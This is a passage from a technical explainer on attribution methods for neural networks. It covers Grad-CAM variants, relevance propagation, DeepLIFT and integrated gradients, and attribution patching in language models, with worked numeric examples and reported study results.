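Grad-CAM can show that a network predicted "tiger cat" because of the region containing the cat, but not whether the cat's stripes mattered. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds this detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the image from guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals in the backward pass. The result shows features such as stripes and ears within the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

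Selvaraju and colleagues tested these combined pictures on people. In the first study, 43 online workers saw explanations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and had to say which kind the explanation was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is clear, but 61% is modest because guessing would be right about half the time.

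In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could therefore identify the better network from either kind of picture, and adding Grad-CAM helped them slightly.

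Neither study used plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the studies don't show how well people understand them. The fine detail is also the weakest part of the combined picture, because Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation tends to reproduce the photograph regardless of which class is being explained.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared each method's maps with occlusion maps. The average rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion more than guided backpropagation did, but all three correlations are weak.

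### What averaging the gradients destroys

Averaging is harmless if all the derivatives in a feature map are equal, as they are after global average pooling. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each location, so the derivatives can differ and even cancel. Take one feature map with four cells and a logit equal to the first cell minus the second:

| Cell | Activation | Derivative | Grad-CAM | Activation × derivative |
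|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 4, and all of it comes from the first cell. But the derivatives average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map a weight of zero and the heatmap is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative correctly attributes the whole logit to the first cell.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the logit equals the first cell's activation, and the four activations are 4, 0, 0 and 8. The average derivative is 1/4, so Grad-CAM's scores are 1, 0, 0 and 2. The fourth cell gets the highest score even though it has no effect on the logit.

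Draelos and Carin's method, *HiResCAM*, skips the averaging:

heatmap(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

HiResCAM is gradient × input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, each product is a weight times an activation, and the network adds up these products to get the logit. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raised the score. With global average pooling, HiResCAM equals the original class activation map, up to a constant. The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

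Draelos and Carin used photographs of 20 kinds of object to measure how far each heatmap was from the locations the network had used. For every class, the distance was zero for HiResCAM and above zero for Grad-CAM. This result follows from the proof, because the network's terms served as the correct answer, but it shows that Grad-CAM's error occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

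Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, averaging 31.8% against 29.1% on a variant of ResNet-34. When online workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps, they judged Grad-CAM's highlighted areas larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlight over everything a feature map responds to, which often includes the rest of the object.

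For this reason, Draelos and Carin object to using overlap to measure an explanation's correctness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and scores badly. The same objection applies to the localisation errors reported by Zhou and colleagues and by Selvaraju and colleagues.

*LayerCAM* also keeps the derivatives separate, but sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to get usable maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids can add detail to the last layer's map. In the example with derivatives 1 and −1, LayerCAM gives the same scores as HiResCAM. The two methods differ when one location has evidence both for and against a class. If two feature maps have activations of 4 and 3 at the same location, with derivatives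 of 1 and −1, HiResCAM gives 4 − 3 = 1 and LayerCAM gives 4.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Most other variants keep one weight per feature map but calculate it differently. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) is meant for photographs with several objects of the same class. The paper gives an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to different objects. The maps have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, and the derivative is 1 in each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects almost vanish from the heatmap.

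Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives. In practice, the coefficient for a cell with derivative g is

1 / (2 + g × Σ A)

where Σ A is the sum of the feature map's activations. If the active cells all have a value of 1, the three weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

Real networks rarely behave like this example. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the coefficients for VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs. The second term in the denominator was usually small compared with 2, so nearly all the coefficients were about one half. A constant coefficient doesn't change the scaled heatmap, and it would return the weights in the example to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. Grad-CAM++ then reduces to Grad-CAM without the negative derivatives. A denominator close to zero produces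 extreme coefficients, the largest in magnitude being about −1.4 million.

Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It treats the coefficients as constants when taking derivatives, although they depend on the activations, and it starts from an equation with infinitely many solutions.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues did get better results with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, leaving mainly the highlighted parts visible. The network's confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. Thirteen people who compared heatmaps for 250 photographs also preferred Grad-CAM++ about twice as often as Grad-CAM, although they rated about a third of the pairs the same. Lerma and Lucas attribute the improvement to dropping the negative derivatives. This prevents the cancellation in the example with derivatives 1 and −1,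 but it also hides evidence that a feature counts against the class.

*Score-CAM* doesn't use derivatives. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. The network scores each masked image, and a softmax over all the scores gives the weights. A layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 extra forward passes, and the masked images may be unlike those the network was trained on. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so Score-CAM can't show that a feature map counts against a class. If the activations are positive too, the final ReLU has nothing to remove, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*.

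*LIFT-CAM* calculates the weights with DeepLIFT. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, set the reference for every feature map to zero, use the Rescale rule to pass the difference in the logit back to the cells, and add up the contributions within each feature map to get its weight. This takes a single backward pass and still gives useful weights when the output is saturated. In the example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), if x₁ and x₂ are cells of two feature maps, all the derivatives at (1, 1) are zero. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM therefore give blank heatmaps, while LIFT-CAM gives each feature map a weight of 0.5.

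Jung and Oh aimed to approximate the Shapley value of each feature map. They estimated these values from 10,000 random orders of the feature maps and compared them with each method's weights on VGG-16. The table also shows the class probability as pixels are added or removed, starting with the highest-scoring, and the share of the heatmap inside a box around the object. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and uses the relative drop in the score as that map's weight.

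| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.443 | 0.089 | 47.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.435 | 0.097 | 49.1% |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.435 | 0.100 | 51.1% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.469 | 0.087 | 51.9% |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.471 | 0.087 | 52.4% |

LIFT-CAM's weights are far closer to the Shapley values than Grad-CAM's, but the difference between their heatmaps' results on the other tests is much smaller. Ablation-CAM does almost as well, but needs one forward pass per feature map. Jung and Oh also warn that tests that multiply the photograph by the heatmap, like the one Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, give an advantage to methods whose heatmaps have large values.

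LIFT-CAM's weights satisfy completeness, but its heatmap does not. The weights add up to the logit minus its value when all the feature maps are zero. Each weight already includes the size of its feature map's activations, and LIFT-CAM multiplies it by those activations again to make the heatmap. If a feature map's values doubled and its outgoing weights in the network halved, the network's output and the original class activation map would stay the same, but that feature map's contribution to LIFT-CAM's heatmap would double.

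*Finer-CAM* keeps the same weighting method but explains the difference between the logits of two classes instead of the logit of one. According to Eshghi and colleagues, ordinary maps work poorly for very similar classes, such as two species of bird, because they highlight everything that supports the class, including features the two species share. Explaining the difference improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars. The result depends on which class the user picks for the comparison.

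### Heatmaps over regions the network cannot use

Using a single weight for a whole feature map assumes that the network treats every location alike. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network that does not. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. This created a *dead zone* in the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, where nothing could affect the output. The network still had the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

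They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the dead zone. For each heatmap, they divided its strength in the dead zone by its strength in the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the summed squares. The correct answer is 0, and a heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49. On pictures made by joining two photographs, the average scores were:

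| Method | Strength in the dead zone |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |

The results were almost the same on the other set, which came from an image generator. If a feature map responds to dogs' faces, the visible dog gives that map a positive weight, so Grad-CAM also highlights the dog in the dead zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a similar result for a small network with random weights and a masked lower half. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the hidden part of the image isn't black.

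HiResCAM avoids the error because the derivatives in the masked rows are zero. LayerCAM should avoid it for the same reason, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test it.

Few real networks have a dead zone, and the error can't occur at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, because every location there has the same weight. The experiment matters more for networks that treat locations differently, such as those with several fully connected layers. For example, Draelos and Carin report that on chest CT scans, Grad-CAM suggested a network had based its findings about the lungs on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

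### A coarse grid and the choice of layer

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation makes the enlarged heatmap look smooth but adds no information. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a network that outlines objects, it missed the thin frames of bicycles, possibly because the grid was too coarse.

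The enlarged map can also put the evidence in the wrong place. It treats each cell as if it depended only on the square directly beneath it, but a cell near the top of the network responds to a much larger patch. In the masked network, HiResCAM's grid was correctly blank in the bottom nine of its 14 rows, and after enlargement this blank area covered 61% of the image. But the unmasked cells also responded to pixels further down, so only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network. The network could use the 37% in between, yet HiResCAM never highlighted it. The proof for HiResCAM applies to cells of the feature maps and doesn't extend to the pixels under them.

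Earlier layers have finer grids, but when Selvaraju and colleagues moved Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the heatmaps got steadily worse at finding the object. Filters in earlier layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur in both the object and the background, and one weight for the whole feature map can't separate the object from the background. In a ResNet with 200 layers, moving from one layer to the next usually changed the heatmap only slightly, except where the size of the feature maps changed.

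Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's top layers before retraining it, which increased the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. The top-5 localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the shortened network classified less accurately. For a network that can't be changed, methods such as LayerCAM combine several layers to get finer detail. Eshghi and colleagues caution that extra detail can amplify noise, and that a sharper map isn't more faithful if it explains the wrong thing. No single layer is the correct one to use, so a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its author states which layer it came from.

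### Activation maps for vision transformers

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can be used on a vision transformer, even though its later layers have no filters sliding across the image. The transformer's patches still form a grid, and each patch has a list of numbers called a *token*. Arranging the first number from every token by patch position gives a grid that both methods can treat as a feature map. The second numbers give another, and so on.

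The last layer is often unsuitable because many transformers calculate the class from one extra token, the *class token*, which gathers information from the patches through attention. After the final attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the result, so their derivatives are zero and the heatmap would be blank. Using a slightly earlier layer solves this. For example, *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applied both methods to the normalisation layer at the start of the last block of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, to check whether the highlighted areas matched signs of eye disease.

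A more basic difficulty is that position is a less reliable guide to what a token represents in a transformer. A convolutional filter takes input only from nearby cells, so a cell's activation describes its own neighbourhood. Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so by the last layers a patch's token may describe something on the other side. Drawing the token's score over the patch's original position can then mislead.

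Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on activation maps, including several methods designed for transformers. Some of these methods start from the attention weights. TS-CAM combines the weights with a score for each patch, and MCTformer trains a separate class token for each class, which gives each class its own attention map. Like the original class activation maps, these methods require a specially trained network. A patch can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the final class, so attention weights alone do not explain a prediction. A method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf therefore passes relevance backwards through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them. It needs different rules for each type of component, so it is harder to apply to a new architecture than Grad-CAM.

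Some recent methods use a second model to improve the map. One uses SAM, a model that outlines objects in photographs, to train the classifier to produce better-shaped maps. Another extends the highlighted area to patches that DINO, a model trained without labels, treats as similar. Eshghi and colleagues point out that such a map partly reflects what the second model learned. A clean outline around a dog may come from SAM, even if the classifier relied only on the dog's face.

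## Where the three families coincide and where they part

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave the same scores for several of the small networks above. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation all use the same backward pass. The methods differ only in the slope they assign to a nonlinear function such as the ReLU.

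### One backward pass with different slopes

The chain rule gives the derivative of an output S with respect to a feature as

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights) × (product of the slopes f′(z))

Here z is the weighted sum, including the bias, that enters a nonlinear function f. Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and replace f′(z) with a different slope for each method. A bar marks a value on the reference:

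| Method | Slope at each nonlinear function | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | f(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | xᵢ − x̄ᵢ |

On a graph of f, gradient × input uses the tangent at z. Relevance propagation uses the line from the origin to the input's point, and DeepLIFT uses the line from the reference's point to the input's point.

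Layer-wise relevance propagation dates from 2015, and its formula doesn't mention derivatives. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below it, in proportion to what each one added to its weighted sum. Under the *epsilon rule*, unit j passes this amount to unit i:

wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The toy network from the first section, S = 3h₁ + h₂, had an output of 12 at (2, 1), all of which came from h₁. The weighted sum inside h₁ was 4, made up of 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. The relevance of 12 therefore splits into 12 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 3 for the bias. Gradient × input also gave 12 for x₁ and −3 for x₂.

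The proof that this rule amounts to a slope of f(z)/z is short if ε is small enough to ignore. Suppose the relevance of unit j is its activation, f(zⱼ), times some factor m. The amount passed to unit i is then

(wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × f(zⱼ) × m = xᵢ × [wⱼᵢ × (f(zⱼ) / zⱼ) × m]

This is again an activation times a factor, and the factor now includes one more weight and one more slope, f(z)/z. The output unit also has this form, so the same argument applies layer by layer down to the input.

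### When the scores are identical

A linear model, S = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, has no nonlinear functions, so the three slopes are not used. With a reference of zero, every method in the table gives feature i a score of aᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients gives this score because the derivative is aᵢ along the whole path, and occlusion does because setting xᵢ to zero lowers the output by aᵢxᵢ.

Relevance propagation also equals gradient × input whenever all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as its derivative. Relevance propagation with the epsilon rule therefore has the same problem with saturation. In the example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), it gives both inputs zero at (1, 1) and assigns the whole output to a bias.

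DeepLIFT gives the same scores as these methods if the network has no biases, the reference is zero and f(0) = 0. Every z̄ is then zero, so DeepLIFT's slope becomes f(z)/z. In a ReLU network of this kind, integrated gradients also gives the same scores. Without biases, halving the input halves every weighted sum, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input, and the gradient stays constant. With a reference of zero, these methods therefore disagree on a ReLU network only because of biases, like the one in each of the earlier examples of saturation and thresholding.

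Relevance propagation gives unreliable scores when the activation function f has a nonzero value at z = 0. The sigmoid, for example, is about 0.5 near z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that on networks with such functions, the scores were concentrated on a few features and made no sense.

### DeepLIFT as a shortcut for integrated gradients

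For a network with one hidden layer and a logit that is a weighted sum of the hidden units, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives exactly the same scores as integrated gradients. As the input moves along the straight line from the reference, the weighted sum inside each hidden unit moves at a constant rate from z̄ to z. So the average of f′ along this line is (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄), which is DeepLIFT's slope. The weights don't change, so the rest of the calculation is the same for both methods.

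A second hidden layer breaks this argument. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

with the input (2, 1), where y = 1, and the reference (0, 0), where y = 0. The inner ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its Rescale slope is 1/2. The same numbers apply to the outer ReLU. DeepLIFT therefore gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5 and x₂ a score of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. The outer ReLU's input rises faster once the inner ReLU switches on halfway along the line, and it reaches zero two thirds of the way along, instead of halfway as the Rescale slope implies. Both ReLUs are then on, with derivatives of 1, for the last third of the line. DeepLIFT also multiplies the two average slopes, which isn't the same as averaging the product of the slopes along the line.

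*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepLIFT as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. DeepLIFT uses a separate straight path at each layer, from the reference activations to the actual ones. Integrated gradients uses a single straight path at the input, and the corresponding path through later layers' activations can curve. This difference also explains why DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network divides its computation into layers.

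The shortcut often works well in practice. Ancona and colleagues found very high agreement between the two methods, except on the recurrent network with gates.

### Grad-CAM as gradient × input at a hidden layer

Ancona and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their comparison because it was designed only for convolutional networks. It still fits the pattern if the feature maps are treated as the input. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, describe Grad-CAM as similar to gradient × input at a hidden layer, with the derivatives averaged over each feature map.

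The match is exact if the logit depends on each feature map only through its average, Fₖ. All the cells of a feature map then have the same derivative, as they do for a class activation map. Before the final ReLU, the cells of feature map k add

Fₖ × ∂S/∂Fₖ

to the heatmap in total, as Deng and colleagues prove. This is gradient × input for a network whose inputs are the averages.

In other networks, the sum of activation × derivative over a feature map equals Grad-CAM's total plus a second term, which is large when strong activations coincide with large derivatives. HiResCAM keeps this second term, which Grad-CAM loses by averaging the derivatives over the map.

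Grad-CAM also has a reference, although the user never chooses it. Gradient × input estimates the effect of setting every input to zero, and Grad-CAM likewise estimates the effect of setting every activation in the chosen layer to zero. After a ReLU, zero activations mean that no filter has detected its pattern, which is arguably a better representation of "nothing there" than a black photograph. The two references usually differ because biases can make filters respond even to a black image. There may be no image that sets the whole layer to zero. Grad-CAM never runs the network with the layer at zero. It only extrapolates from the slope at the actual activations, which is why its heatmap for the saturated example network was blank.

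### Sensitivity-n

Completeness tests an attribution against the removal of all the features, and occlusion measures the removal of one. Ancona and colleagues combined these into a property called *Sensitivity-n*. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions of those features add up to the drop in the output when they are all set to zero:

Σ attributions in the set = S(x) − S(x with the set at zero)

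Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When N is the total number of features, Sensitivity-N is completeness with a zero reference, so integrated gradients satisfies it.

No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if the features interact. In the example network at (1, 1), removing either input alone changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires two scores of zero. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1. No pair of scores can meet both requirements. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare satisfy the property for every n only when the model is linear. Occlusion and integrated gradients also satisfy it on a function like x₁² + x₂², because removing one feature there doesn't change what the other contributes.

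A method can still come close, so they measured how closely. For each n, from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drop in the output. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs from each dataset:

- On *MNIST* digits, with two architectures and four nonlinear functions, occlusion did best for small sets. Its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, which also happened in every other experiment. With ReLUs, relevance propagation and gradient × input gave the same results, as the proof requires.
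- On *CIFAR-10* photographs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT again agreed closely with each other.
- On *ImageNet* photographs, with the much larger Inception v3 network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. This goes with the speckled heatmaps they produced.
- On *IMDB* film reviews, a shallow network gave nearly perfect correlations for every method and almost every n. The network was close to linear, with each word adding to the output regardless of the words around it. The recurrent network, which was equally accurate at 87.3%, behaved differently and separated the methods.

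The choice of n, the number of pixels removed, can change which ranking lowers the output more. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a digit one at a time, following occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it more. Neither ranking is wrong, because occlusion had found the pixels that mattered most individually, while integrated gradients had found a group that mattered together.

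These correlations depend on the value that replaces a removed pixel. The researchers set removed pixels to zero, which was mid-grey in their MNIST images because pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes.

### Scoring hidden units

The backward pass calculates a slope for every unit it goes through, so the same formulas can score hidden units, with the unit's activation in place of the feature's value. Researchers use these scores to find which parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour.

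The usual starting point is *activation patching*, a form of occlusion inside the network. For example, a model should complete "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". A second prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the original prompt with one component's activation copied from the second run. The change in the output is that component's effect. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

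*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂S/∂a

Here a is a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the second. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference, but the sign is reversed because it measures the effect of switching to the reference.

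Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all the weight goes to one position and small changes don't shift it. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

They also found that attribution patching can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.1. To reveal such components, they repeat the backward pass, blocking one layer's gradient each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Even without these fixes, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other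 shortcuts they tested, on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The size of the errors depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with activation patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

They trace most of the error to the layers after the component, whose response to a large change isn't a straight line. Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the slope itself changes. For x × x at x = 3, where gradient × input gave twice the output, the first-order estimate of setting x to zero is −18. The second-order term is +9, which gives the true change of −9. The correction can't help with a saturated ReLU, where the second derivative is also zero,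 but language models mostly use smooth functions. For large changes, the method takes several smaller steps. The table gives the errors in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who receives the object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
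| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives the object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Five corrected steps use the same number of backward passes as ten points of integrated gradients and give similar results. Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on the larger models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. On Pythia-410M, a single corrected step overshot and more than doubled the error.

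None of the methods did well on factual recall. This is surprising, because integrating the gradient along one component's path should give that component's exact effect if the points are close enough together. Either ten points are far too few for this task or the error has another source.

Changing the slopes takes less computation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the slopes of relevance propagation. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies z by a factor that depends on z. RelP treats this factor as a constant, which gives the slope f(z)/z from the first table, and also holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant. For the fully connected layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, with no additional passes. The gains were smaller for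 the outputs of attention layers.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that matching activation patching is the wrong goal. Suppose an attention layer gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If something suppresses the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second and the output is still 1. This is the logical "or" of the example network again, and activation patching gives both positions a score of zero. The gradient does the same. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, the derivative with respect to the attention score that produces it is

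sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The difference gⱼ − gₖ is zero for the two positions with equal values, and the weight sₖ is zero for the third, so every term is zero. Edin and colleagues therefore make the weights more even in the backward pass. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for instance, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 for each of the first two positions.

Their method, GIM, did best in a test from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether a selected part of a model can reproduce the whole model's behaviour. But when Zhang and Wang compared its scores with the effects of changing one component at a time, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two findings are compatible because GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together. Sensitivity-n shows that a single set of scores can't be accurate for both kinds of change when components interact.

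Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for one prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer, some of them chosen to represent the whole layer, and shifted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error of that sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

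Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can correct the average effects on others, but this is only safe if the measured prompts are representative. The correction cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual recall on two models. On another task, it raised the error for one of those models by 52%, probably because the measured prompts were not typical.

### The methods side by side

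In the table, completeness refers to the scores before any final ReLU. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT both need a rule for every type of layer. Covert and Lee note that relevance propagation doesn't automatically support residual connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Methods that use a hidden layer's activations are not implementation invariant, because those activations can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

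| Method | Quantity read | Reference | Completeness | Implementation invariance | Resolution | Architectures | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives at the input | None | No | Yes | Input feature | Any differentiable network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | Derivatives and input values | Zero, implicit | Only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Yes | Input feature | Any differentiable network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
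| Integrated gradients | Derivatives along a path | Chosen by the user | Yes, apart from numerical error | Yes | Input feature | Any differentiable network | 1 forward and 1 backward per point, usually 20 to 300 points |
| Relevance propagation (epsilon rule) | Weights and activations | Zero, implicit | Only without biases and if f(0) = 0 | Only where it equals gradient × input | Input feature | Those with a rule for every layer | 1 forward, 1 backward |
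| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Weights and differences in activation | Chosen by the user | Yes, if products have their own rule | No | Input feature | Those with a rule for every layer | 2 forward, 1 backward for one reference |
| Class activation map | Last feature maps and class weights | Zero activations, implicit | Yes, for the average of the cells | No | Grid cell | Global average pooling and one linear layer | 1 forward |
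| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and averaged derivatives | Zero activations, implicit | Only where it matches a class activation map | No | Grid cell | Networks with a spatial grid of activations | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

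## What the choice of reference decides

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT leave the reference to the user. A different path only moves credit between features, as Kavak and Wachinger explain, but a different reference also changes how much credit there is to share. The example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), illustrates this at (1, 1), where y = 1. Both methods give these scores:

| Reference | y at the reference | Rise to explain | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
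|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the line from (0.5, 0) to (1, 1), the sum x₁ + x₂ grows from 0.5 to 2 and passes 1 a third of the way along. Both derivatives are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages 1/3. x₁ moves by 0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6, and x₂ moves by 1, so its attribution is 1/3. In DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input falls by 1.5 and its output by 0.5, so its multiplier is also 1/3. From (1, 0), y is 1 all the way to the input.

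All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. Attribution against the reference (0, 0) measures what the two inputs achieved together, starting from nothing. Against (1, 0), it measures what x₂ added when x₁ was already present, which was nothing. Shapley values depend on the reference too. The single-reference version defined in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives each input 0.5, 0.25 and 0 against the same three references. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit reference as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked.

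### A feature equal to its reference scores zero

Integrated gradients scores a feature by multiplying its difference from the reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by an average derivative. DeepLIFT multiplies the same difference by a coefficient called a multiplier. A feature at its reference value therefore scores zero, however much the network's output depends on it.

A network that detects darkness in a single pixel could compute F = 1 − x, where x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A black pixel gives the maximum output of 1. The pixel's score is 1 against a white reference, 0.5 against mid-grey and 0 against black.

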